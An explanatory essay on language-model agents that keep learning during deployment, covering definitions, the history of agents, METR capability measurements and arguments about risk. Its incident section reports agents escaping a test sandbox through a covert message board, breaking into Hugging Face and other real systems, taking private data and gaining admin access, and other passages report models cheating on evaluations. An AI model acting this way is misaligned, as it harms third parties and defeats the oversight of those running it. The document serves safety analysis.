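# Language-model agents that keep learning, as a route to dangerous AI

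## What is a scaffolded agent, and what does it mean for one to keep learning?

A language-model agent is a computer system that works towards a goal over many steps. It combines a large language model, which produces text, with a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions it proposes and returns the results. Auto-GPT made this design widely known in 2023, and coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex use it today. Continual learning means that the agent's work also changes it lastingly, so that a job it does on Monday affects how it does another on Friday. Some AI safety researchers regard agents that learn this way as a possible route to dangerous AI.

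### The model and its weights

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple, connected computing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. Text enters the network as tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The network uses the tokens so far to compute how likely each possible next token is. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. For any given text, the weights determine those probabilities.

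Training sets a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes pre-training as the first stage. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the network over an enormous collection of text and other material for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Post-training then refines the model with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers then connect the model to other software and deploy the combined system. "Deployment" here includes use by the developer's own staff as well as by customers.

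The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order of development as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The model's weights no longer change after the freeze, so testers examine the same model that people later use. The company may later collect feedback, train a successor and test that too, but each version stays the same while it is in use.

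A fixed model therefore keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that someone who explains a subject to the model one day will have to explain it again in the next conversation, unless the system keeps notes. The model can use only its weights and the text in its context window, which has a maximum length in tokens. Instructions, conversation, files and the model's own reply must all fit within that limit.

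### One job, step by step

An agent uses a loop to turn single replies into finished work. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop from inside OpenAI. Suppose a user reports that the login page rejects any password containing a space. The work might divide as follows.

| Stage | What the model does | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | | Assembles the standing instructions, the list of tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request, and sends them to the model |
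| Plan | Writes a short plan: find the login code, reproduce the fault, correct it | Adds the plan to the text |
| Tool call | Outputs a request to search the files | Checks permissions and runs the search |
| Result | | Adds the search results to the text and calls the model again |
| Note | Outputs a line worth keeping: the tests fail unless the database is running | Saves the line in a file |
| Next step | Outputs a correction, then a request to run the tests | Changes the file, runs the tests and adds their outcome |
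| Stop | Outputs a message to the user and no further tool request | Ends the loop and hands control back |

Real jobs take more rounds than this. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes an agent that reads several files, runs the tests, edits the code, tests again, fixes a style error and tests once more before submitting its work. The model does the reasoning at each step, and the harness (another word for the scaffold) does the rest. Bolin says a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

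Codex sends the model the whole history again at every round. That growing text carries the work from one step to the next, while the model's weights stay the same. When the text passes a set length, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version, a procedure called compaction. The corrected code and the note about the database remain after the session ends. If the scaffold loads that note at the start of the next job, the agent will start the database before it runs the tests, so it has learned something even though its weights have not changed.

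### What counts as continual learning

The essay series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* counts an agent as continually learning if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, meaning lasting changes that affect its later work.

Adaptation within a session does not count as continual learning. After a failed test, an agent tries a different edit because the failure is in its context window, but it loses that information when the window is cleared. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses persistence as the criterion. Searching through many candidate answers can improve a system's reply to one question, but it is not continual learning unless it leaves a lasting change in the system. Even a change to the weights may not persist. One method compared in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) adjusts some weights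 in response to each input and resets them before the next.

Online learning is a narrower idea than continual learning and concerns when updates happen. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a setting in which predictions, feedback and updates alternate as experience arrives, regardless of which part of the system is updated. An agent that revises its notes after every job learns online, while one that processes a month of records in a single pass learns continually but not online. A company's periodic release of a new model differs from both, because staff train the successor away from users and the old version learns nothing in the meantime.

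Five everyday cases show where the definition holds firmly and where it gets soft.

A long chat does not normally count as continued learning. But it differs little in practice from permanent memory if the session runs for months and compaction preserves the main points, or if a summary of the session opens the next one.

A saved preference counts as learning. When a user asks for British spelling and the product stores the request and inserts it into every later conversation, the change happens during use, lasts, and affects later output. The learning is very modest, since the agent gains no new abilities.

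The clearest example of learning with a fixed model is a skill file that the agent writes itself. An agent might work out how to deploy a company's website after several failed attempts, write the procedure down, and follow it the next time. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent refines its use of a tool after a failed call and applies the better procedure to later tasks.

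A prompt edited by humans is harder to classify. Programmers who use coding agents keep files of standing rules for them and revise those files as a project changes. Hou and colleagues count such files among the carriers of continual learning. The revisions do change the agent's behaviour lastingly, but the programmer does most of the learning, by noticing the fault and choosing the remedy, and the agent can change no faster than people write. It seems best to call this a weak form of continual learning. It is stronger if the programmer only tells the agent to write down what went wrong and lets it choose the wording.

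The nightly weight update is hard to classify as either continual learning or periodic release, and something very like it already exists. Cursor, a maker of programming tools, trains its Composer model on what users do with it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. The company collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version, turns users' reactions into scores, adjusts the weights, tests the result and deploys it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours. This is continual learning by the definition above, because the model learns from the agent's own work, the service never pauses, and the model could change more than thirty times in a week. One could also call it an unusually rapid series of releases, since each version stays fixed while people use it. A nightly update without the tests would still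 be continual learning, but with less protection.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses the term more narrowly, only for changes to the weights, and explicitly excludes memory and document retrieval. It does so because an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That difference is why text-based learning (notes, skills, prompts and code around a fixed model) and weight-based learning need separate treatment. But it doesn't justify excluding text-based learning, because a note can change what an agent does just as a new weight can.

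Other definitions tie learning to improvement. Zhao and colleagues require that updates aim to improve later performance while preserving useful earlier abilities, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* refers to increasing competence as the world changes. These definitions suit engineers who want better agents. The plainer definition fits a question about danger better because it includes changes for the worse, whereas under the others an agent that grew more careless with every job might not count as learning.

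### What can change, and the rule by which it changes

Updates can go to any of five parts of an agent:

- the weights, where a change can affect the model's behaviour on any task;
- the context window, whose contents last only as long as the session or the summary that succeeds it;
- the memory bank, a store outside the model from which the scaffold fetches entries that bear on the present job, and which may hold many entries that it rarely fetches;
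- the scaffold, including the standing instructions and the code that determines when to plan, how to divide a job and when to call the model;
- the tools, to which an agent can add by writing a program and keeping it for reuse.

Hou and colleagues observe that, moving from weights to memory bank to context window, writing takes fewer resources and the contents become easier for people to interpret, but recall becomes less reliable. A company that wants robust skills therefore has some reason to prefer the weights, where it is hardest for an overseer to see what the agent has learned.

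Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, put the process into a formula. They treat the agent as a set of components

θ = (M, mem, T, W),

where M is the model, mem the memory, T the tools and W the workflow, meaning the arrangement of steps that the scaffold imposes. (Elsewhere θ often stands for the weights alone.) On a task the agent produces a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₖ), a record of the situations s that it met and the actions a that it took. It then receives feedback r, which may come from outside, such as a test result, or from the agent's own criticism of its work. An update rule f turns the old components, the record and the feedback into new components:

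θ′ = f(θ, τ, r).

In the login example, τ is the record of searches, edits and tests, r is the report that the tests passed, and f adds a line about the database to mem and leaves M, T and W unchanged. Cursor's procedure changes M instead. Applying f after each task gives θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ). The agent that begins the hundredth task therefore depends on the previous ninety-nine tasks and their order, so two copies of a tested agent will become different if they are used in different offices.

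In the same notation, the designer aims to choose the f that maximizes the sum of u(τᵢ, rᵢ) over all tasks, where the utility u typically measures performance. Maximizing this sum does not by itself preserve refusals or safety rules. They survive if they happen to help performance, or if the designer writes them into u or f.

The feedback is also incomplete. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) models an agent's surroundings as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of acting with limited information. The agent receives only observations of the true state of its surroundings, such as the visible part of a web page, and a reward for progress towards its goal, which can be a number or a remark such as "Good job!". An update rule can use only what is recorded, so if a customer praises an answer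 that later proves wrong, the update is based on the praise alone.

In the formula, f stays the same. Zhao and colleagues write a nearly identical rule but give it an index, Uₙ, because an agent that revises its own procedures for learning or checking changes the rule for its next update. They reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for this case, so an agent that only stores notes, however many, does not qualify.

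### What "dangerous" means here

An agent is dangerous, in the sense that matters here, if it can do serious harm and either people misuse it or it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A highly capable agent that does what responsible people ask may be merely useful, and an agent with bad goals is not dangerous if it is too weak to act on them.

Continual learning could change what an agent can do or what it tends to do. A Lawfare article on training during use distinguishes the two: updates might give a model a new capacity, such as conducting a cyberattack, or they might change how it tends to use the capacities it already has, for instance by bringing back a bias that the developer had removed. Each kind of change needs its own evidence. If an agent completes more programming jobs after a month of experience, that is evidence about its ability but doesn't settle what its goals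 are. If it begins to grant requests that it used to refuse, it has become easier to misuse, though it may be no more skilled and may have no unintended goal.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard term "misaligned" for a system that pursues objectives other than those intended. It distinguishes misalignment from loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does. Sufficient safety measures might keep even a misaligned system under control.

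Uuk and colleagues also graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They rated the overall case for loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. Six of the eight properties received the same grade. The two available studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results, and the evidence for situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, leaned negative. None of the studies scored high on whether its findings would carry over from the laboratory to real use. The studies tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier.

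## How far have agents built on fixed models come since Auto-GPT?

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small Edinburgh software company, published Auto-GPT on GitHub on 30 March 2023, the month OpenAI released its model GPT-4. Three days later Yohei Nakajima, a venture capital investor in Seattle, published BabyAGI. Each wrote a scaffold that called GPT-4 repeatedly to pursue a goal the user had typed in, and neither trained a model. Agents in 2026 still run on loops of this kind, usually around a fixed model, but the best can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a working day.

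### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Nakajima had noticed people asking ChatGPT to act as a start-up's co-founder and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company, according to Kahn's *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023). The program he ended up with was more modest. It keeps a list of tasks and works through it in a loop, which Belcic and Stryker, in *What is BabyAGI?*, divide into three stages. If the objective is to start a mobile app company, one round might go like this:

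1. Execution. The scaffold takes the first task on the list, for instance "find out which apps we would compete with", fetches earlier results that bear on it, and has GPT-4 write an answer.
2. Task creation. The scaffold shows GPT-4 that answer together with the objective and asks what else needs doing. GPT-4 might add "compare the competitors' prices".
3. Prioritisation. GPT-4 puts the list in a new order, and the loop starts again with whatever is now at the top.

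The earlier results come from a vector database. It converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then looks up the stored texts closest to the present task. The agent would be a continual learner if the user kept this database from one job to the next, but in practice it was mostly used for a single job. *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an April 2023 article in the Latent Space newsletter, questioned why people were using such databases to hold about ten items.

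The first version of Nakajima's BabyAGI only wrote answers, though other programmers soon added the ability to act on them. Auto-GPT had about 7,300 lines of code, compared with fewer than 150 in the original BabyAGI. Auto-GPT could search the web, copy code repositories, send tweets and start other agents. By default it asked the user to approve every step, but in "continuous" mode it ran without approval.

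Within two weeks Auto-GPT was the top trending project on GitHub. People posted videos of agents looking for sales leads, researching products and debugging software. Richards demonstrated an agent whose only goal was to increase its user's net worth. Fears arose just as quickly, and Kahn listed cyberattacks, fraud, mass-produced misinformation, and purchases and appointments that the user never wanted. Oren Etzioni, an emeritus computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that it was easy to imagine such systems becoming hard to control. But he thought the most immediate risk was a large bill from OpenAI, which charged for every call to the model.

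### Why the first agents failed

The bill was a realistic worry because the agents often kept running without making progress. In BabyAGI, every finished task can generate new ones, so the list may never empty, and only the model that proposes a new task checks whether it is worth doing. A failed attempt also stays in the agent's context window, and a weak model tends to propose much the same thing again. Latent Space judged the continuous mode "very likely to go wrong" and advised users to watch it closely.

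Even an agent that keeps moving forward struggles with long jobs, because small error rates compound. If a job takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is pⁿ.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Length of job with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 8% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | about 61% | about 69 steps |
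| 99.9% | about 95% | about 693 steps |

An agent that gets each step right 19 times out of 20 would fail at more than nine in ten of these jobs. The last column also shows why progress can look sudden. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% barely changes any single step, but it makes the longest feasible job ten times longer.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, and neither assumption holds well. If the 95% agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 0.5% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 8% to about 78%. Recovery therefore matters about as much as accuracy, and the agents of 2023 were poor at it.

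An agent's failures are also not independent of one another. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, describes how an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run were a coin toss, all six would come out the same way on only about 3% of tasks. Much of an agent's failure therefore comes from particular things it cannot do, and running it again will not help with those.

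### What changed

In 2023 the scaffold had to supply much of an agent's method for working through a task. In 2022 researchers had found that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt made GPT-3 much better at test problems. Another group had devised ReAct, a prompt template that makes a model alternate between writing out its reasoning and calling a tool. BabyAGI's separate prompts for creating and ordering tasks served a similar purpose. From 2024 onwards developers trained these habits into the models. OpenAI's first "reasoning model", o1, released in December 2024, works through a problem in writing before it answers.

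Developers also began to apply reinforcement learning to whole tasks. A model trained only to imitate text has seen many finished solutions but comparatively few records of somebody getting stuck, noticing it and trying another way. In the newer training, the model practises doing the task itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that carry out the model's actions, such as editing a presentation. The model earns a reward for completing the task. If checking its work or abandoning a dead end makes success more likely, training reinforces those habits, including the kind of recovery that Auto-GPT lacked. Training can also reinforce cheating if cheating earns the reward.

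Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits it with the gains in coding and mathematics. The article adds that the method is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or slow to appear.

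Longer context windows and better tools also helped. The early projects relied on vector databases partly because little text fitted in the window, and a similarity search can easily miss the one result that matters. Codex avoids that search by resending the job's history. A tool that runs the project's tests lets the agent check its work against something other than the model's own judgement, which BabyAGI could not do.

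### How much comes from the scaffold?

METR's measurements give a rough idea of the model's share. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, sets out METR's estimates of the length of software task that successive models could complete, measured by how long the task takes a human programmer:

- GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT: about 30 seconds
- GPT-4 (March 2023): 4 minutes
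- o1 (December 2024): 40 minutes
- GPT-5 (August 2025): 3 hours
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026): 12 hours

Time horizons grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every five months. The scaffolds changed much less. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ReAct scaffold, a design older than Auto-GPT. On the strictest reading of the result, its time horizon was about 11 hours, some 170 times GPT-4's. Auto-GPT could already write and run code in 2023, but this didn't make it reliable.

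The comparison is not controlled. METR picks a scaffold for each model from several and adjusts it to remove spurious failures, and a ReAct program written in 2026 is surely better than one from 2022. Running GPT-4 in a 2026 scaffold would be more informative. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that much of the recent advance probably comes from code interpreters, checking tools and harnesses rather than larger models, but he gives no figures. He may well be right about some products, but the scaffold seems unlikely to account for most of a 180-fold change when today's models do so well in such simple loops.

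The scaffold seems to matter more for how an agent behaves. After the security incident described below, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models would break into surrounding computer systems during a hard exercise. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the same model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary scaffold and standing instructions.

### Where agents stand in late 2026

METR calls its measure the 50% time horizon. It has skilled people attempt each task and records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating an agent's probability of success p to the human time t, in the form

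log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log t,

where a and b are numbers fitted separately for each agent. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is where log t = a/b. It measures difficulty and not endurance: an agent with a two-hour horizon often finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

By spring 2026 the best agents were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR had expanded its task set from 170 to 228 in January, but only 31 of those tasks take a person eight hours or more. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

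METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same scaffold, and the model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how those attempts are scored. R&D World reported that the estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

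METR's newest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, ability on some kinds of task is still growing exponentially, while judgement lags behind. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

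Statisticians and other outsiders have also checked the time-horizon figures. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated them for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On this reading, the tenfold gain between GPT-4 and o1 was less impressive than it looked, and the gains since then are more impressive than they look. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend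 is more reliable than any single estimate.

It is less certain that the trend describes ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the horizons implied by the METR trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the longer horizons by converting scores on a different index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

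METR's tasks are self-contained, so that they are fair to people and agents who have never seen them before. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, because somebody who already knew the project would often need less time. The time horizon therefore measures how good an agent is when it is new to a project, and it cannot show whether the agent would be better after a month.

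Agents have also reached the general public. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects, without waiting for a request. Meta's rival agent, Muse, had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada within a month and a half, according to figures from Mark Zuckerberg that CNA reported in October. A company now has to guard millions of accounts against unwanted purchases, which were one of Kahn's worries about a hobbyist's program in 2023.

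### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking skills without the safeguards it applies to public products. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found a way to use an internal software store as a message board, and then to reach the internet through it. From there they entered Hugging Face's servers, looking for solutions to their test problems, and took some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reports that an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research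 found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board.

OpenAI traces much of this to tasks that may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems agents discussed on the message board. The agents seldom gave up. Some refused to take part when they saw what the others were doing, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data.

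The disclosure led Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that across six of these runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The agents had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so they reached these systems without breaking out of the test environment. They treated the systems as part of the exercise.

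The three models involved reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, and considers them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic later found a fourth case, in which an agent had made its own exercise impossible and tried to quit, but couldn't because of a flaw in the test. OpenAI has described further unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol in tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

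There is no sign that lasting learning played a part in Anthropic's three original cases. The company describes no notes or updates that passed from one run to another, and a false belief about the surroundings, together with an instruction to attack, seems enough to explain what happened. Agents built on fixed models can therefore do real damage without lasting learning. This weakens any version of the argument in which continual learning is what makes harmless agents dangerous.

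OpenAI mentions no change to the models' weights during the July tests, but it thinks earlier training may have contributed to the research model's later behavior. During a training run that contributed to that model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and the training rewarded this. That was ordinary training before deployment, so it doesn't count as continual learning.

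The notes on the message board meet the definition of text-based learning, because they outlasted the job that produced them and changed how later jobs went, even though nobody had designed the system to learn. The board often began with an agent leaving a note for itself as external memory, which other agents then found and built on. OpenAI says that pooling discoveries in this way let the agents achieve much more than any one of them might have alone. OpenAI's security team wiped the board in early July when it rebuilt the software store, without realising how much the board mattered, but agents had made a new one by 8 July. Deleting the files had not removed the tendency to look for such a channel, which was in the model's weights.

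## Why might adding learning make such agents dangerous?

Agents can already do real damage without lasting learning, so the worry is about what learning would add. The argument has six premises:

1. A loop turns a language model into something that pursues goals.
2. Without lasting learning, such an agent's abilities meet a ceiling on work that is both long and novel.
3. Lasting learning would lift that ceiling.
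4. Companies have strong reasons to add it.
5. Learning changes the agent's behaviour after its developer has finished the safety work.
6. Some of those changes would be harmful and hard to notice.

If all six hold, companies will build agents that are more capable than today's and that gradually become different from the systems anyone tested.

Most of this argument appears in Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Herd argued that memory would make agents much more employable and that new beliefs could change how an agent applies its values. Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) also argued that learning in the weights may be close, and pointed out that much safety research assumes frozen weights. Subramani, Arike and colleagues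 (2026), in the essay series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, applied the second and third premises to AI research and worked out the last two in the most detail.

The first premise needs little defence after the July incident, provided that "pursues goals" describes what an agent does and not what it feels. The fifth rests on the fact that safety testers examine a fixed object, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative puts it. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) adds that many alignment methods used in training also assume a single model that stays the same. Herd illustrates the sixth with an imagined office agent that learns where to file a report and later concludes that AI agents are a kind of person. The second belief could change whom the agent tries to help, yet both would enter its memory in the same way. Learning might also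 weaken an agent's refusals. Premises 2 to 4 address the separate question of whether learning would make agents much more capable.

### The case that learning is the bottleneck

Herd compares a fixed model to an employee with dense anterograde amnesia, who keeps old knowledge but cannot form new memories. Such an employee could do simple office work from written instructions, but even data entry goes better once somebody has noticed which mistakes keep coming up. The supervisor could add an instruction for every special case. Developers have usually handled agents this way, and Herd reports that they find it maddening.

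Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, made a similar case in June 2025 with the example of a video editor. After six months, a human editor knows Patel's preferences, the channel and what its audience likes, but no AI system could learn all that on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that AI has spread slowly outside programming because the models lack abilities that the work requires. People often say instead that new technology takes time to reach businesses, but Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who observed that skilled immigrants fit into an economy straight away.

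In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also named the lack of continual learning as a shortcoming of current agents. He listed several shortcomings, including insufficient intelligence and an inability to use computers well, and expected fixing them all to take about a decade. On that view, the lack of continual learning is a bottleneck, but adding it would not be enough.

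Subramani, Arike and colleagues give what may be the most consequential example, which is AI research. Human AI researchers improve by writing proposals and code, seeing what fails, and applying the lessons to their next project. Language-model agents collectively gain research experience much faster than any person does, but nothing has yet made them as good at whole research projects as a capable person becomes after years of practice. An agent that could turn its experience into skill might speed up the development of its own successors.

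Patel's evidence from adoption is weaker than it looks, because employers who try an agent and give up may do so because it makes too many mistakes, not because it is forgetful. Time horizons also grew in METR's tests even though the agents could not learn from one task to the next, which counts against a permanent ceiling on what agents can do without such learning.

Herd anticipated this reply in 2025, suggesting that METR's tasks might in effect have been selected for needing little memory, which fits with their being designed for newcomers. The second premise is therefore more plausible if it claims only that an agent that keeps nothing from its work will be no better at a job after six months than on the first day, though a newer model may start from a higher level. This limitation hardly matters for fixing one isolated bug but probably matters a great deal for running a department.

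### Byrnes's claim that understanding must be in the weights

Byrnes goes further than Patel in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Language models first acquire their abilities by imitating text. People learn by changing the connections in their brains. To imitate a person who is learning, a fixed model would have to reproduce the effects of millions of such changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading. Byrnes thinks this is unrealistic for anything he would call real continual learning.

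In the discussion below the essay he offers a thought experiment. Suppose a company trains a language model on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Could the model solve hard problems that go beyond the books? Byrnes predicts that it could not, for the following reasons:

- A model computes each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of earlier ones.
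- Linear algebra is a chain of concepts. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices.
- If the chain needs more steps than one pass allows, the model will not understand the later concepts well enough to write a useful next token.
- Writing notes does not help, because at the next token the same weights must make sense of the books and the notes all over again.

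A human student avoids the problem because her brain changes as she reads. After a few weeks, she understands sentences that used to be gibberish to her. Byrnes adds that if she could send her notes back to her earlier self, they would not help much, since they would be one more textbook to study.

One commenter objected to the last step. Each token a model writes is fed back into its first layer, so long written reasoning can contain far more consecutive steps than a single pass. The model might write an explanation of matrices so well suited to itself that its early layers process the idea at once, leaving the later layers free to work on eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning could reward such explanations. Byrnes replied that good textbooks already contain explanations like that, and that no text could convey eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra.

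The disagreement is about whether such a text could exist for some future model, and nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes cites indirect evidence. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on pre-training data, which makes sense if models mostly use concepts they learned in training. Models also tend to fail in unusual private codebases, where many unfamiliar parts depend on each other. More important for the argument about danger, the commenter also argued that automating AI research may not require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, because the necessary statistics and computer science are already in the training data.

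Byrnes's claim covers only models whose weights stay fixed, and he explicitly leaves open whether a program that kept retraining a language model on its own experience could work. If he is right, notes and skill files will never raise the limit on an agent's abilities very far, and the third premise holds only for learning that changes the weights. If retraining also fails, language-model agents are not the route to the most dangerous systems, which would have to come from some other design.

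### The case that notes and new models are enough

Other writers think agents can get most of the benefit without updating any weights. According to *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the field largely treats continual learning as a matter of managing the context window. The most detailed defence of this approach is HunterJay's *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026). In its scheme, the agent finishes each task by writing a few short memories it will always see and longer documentation it can look up. Every few months, a more capable model takes over the files.

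HunterJay checks whether the memories would fit. Let C be the size of the context window, T the space that a task needs, k the number of tasks per day and m the length of the memories from each task, with lengths in tokens. The window fills up after

(C − T) / (k × m) days.

An agent with a window of 1,000,000 tokens that reserves 500,000 for the task has 500,000 left for memories. If it does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens of memories from each, it can run for 50 days before that space is full. If it saves only 1,000 tokens a day in total, it can run for 500 days. By then a new model will have arrived, which may have a longer window and be able to compress the old memories.

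HunterJay acknowledges that the numbers are invented. Choosing what to store is harder than storing it, because the agent has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, and which of those things will be useful in jobs it hasn't seen. HunterJay attributes the weakness of early memory features to poor judgement about this, and expects direct training to improve that judgement. But notes can only supply information, so in this scheme gains in general intelligence come from the next model.

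Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, changed his mind in February 2026 after using coding agents. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it looked through his old work and found, for example, that a dataset had needed an unusual preparation step two months earlier. Ball saw this as a kind of learning on the job that needed no breakthrough. The same month, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that skills and context would solve most of the problem, and that this would be clear within the year. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview of the dispute, quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that continued scaling should produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

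Knoche takes this view seriously, comparing it to the way aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. But he doubts that it is entirely right. Context windows remain limited, finding the right passage among millions of tokens is difficult, and learning from context probably recombines concepts the model already has. Changing the model's weights might let it form new ones.

If notes are enough, agents will be continual learners by the plain definition, and premises 3 to 6 of the argument will still apply to them, with the advantage that people can read what the agents have learned. HunterJay accepts this and concludes that the industry is already making continual learners. But if frequent new models are enough by themselves, the second premise fails. Companies could then get very capable agents while testing each version before release, and the danger would come mostly from capability.

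### What the autumn's proofs show about fixed models

The strongest recent evidence against a low ceiling comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 papers by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that they included 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, by one ranking. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says that a single agent produced nearly all of the results, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

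A ceiling on novel work anywhere near the level of ordinary research would have prevented these results. One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In March, Byrnes had supported his claim by citing an apparent agreement among mathematicians that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frames, but that evidence is now much weaker.

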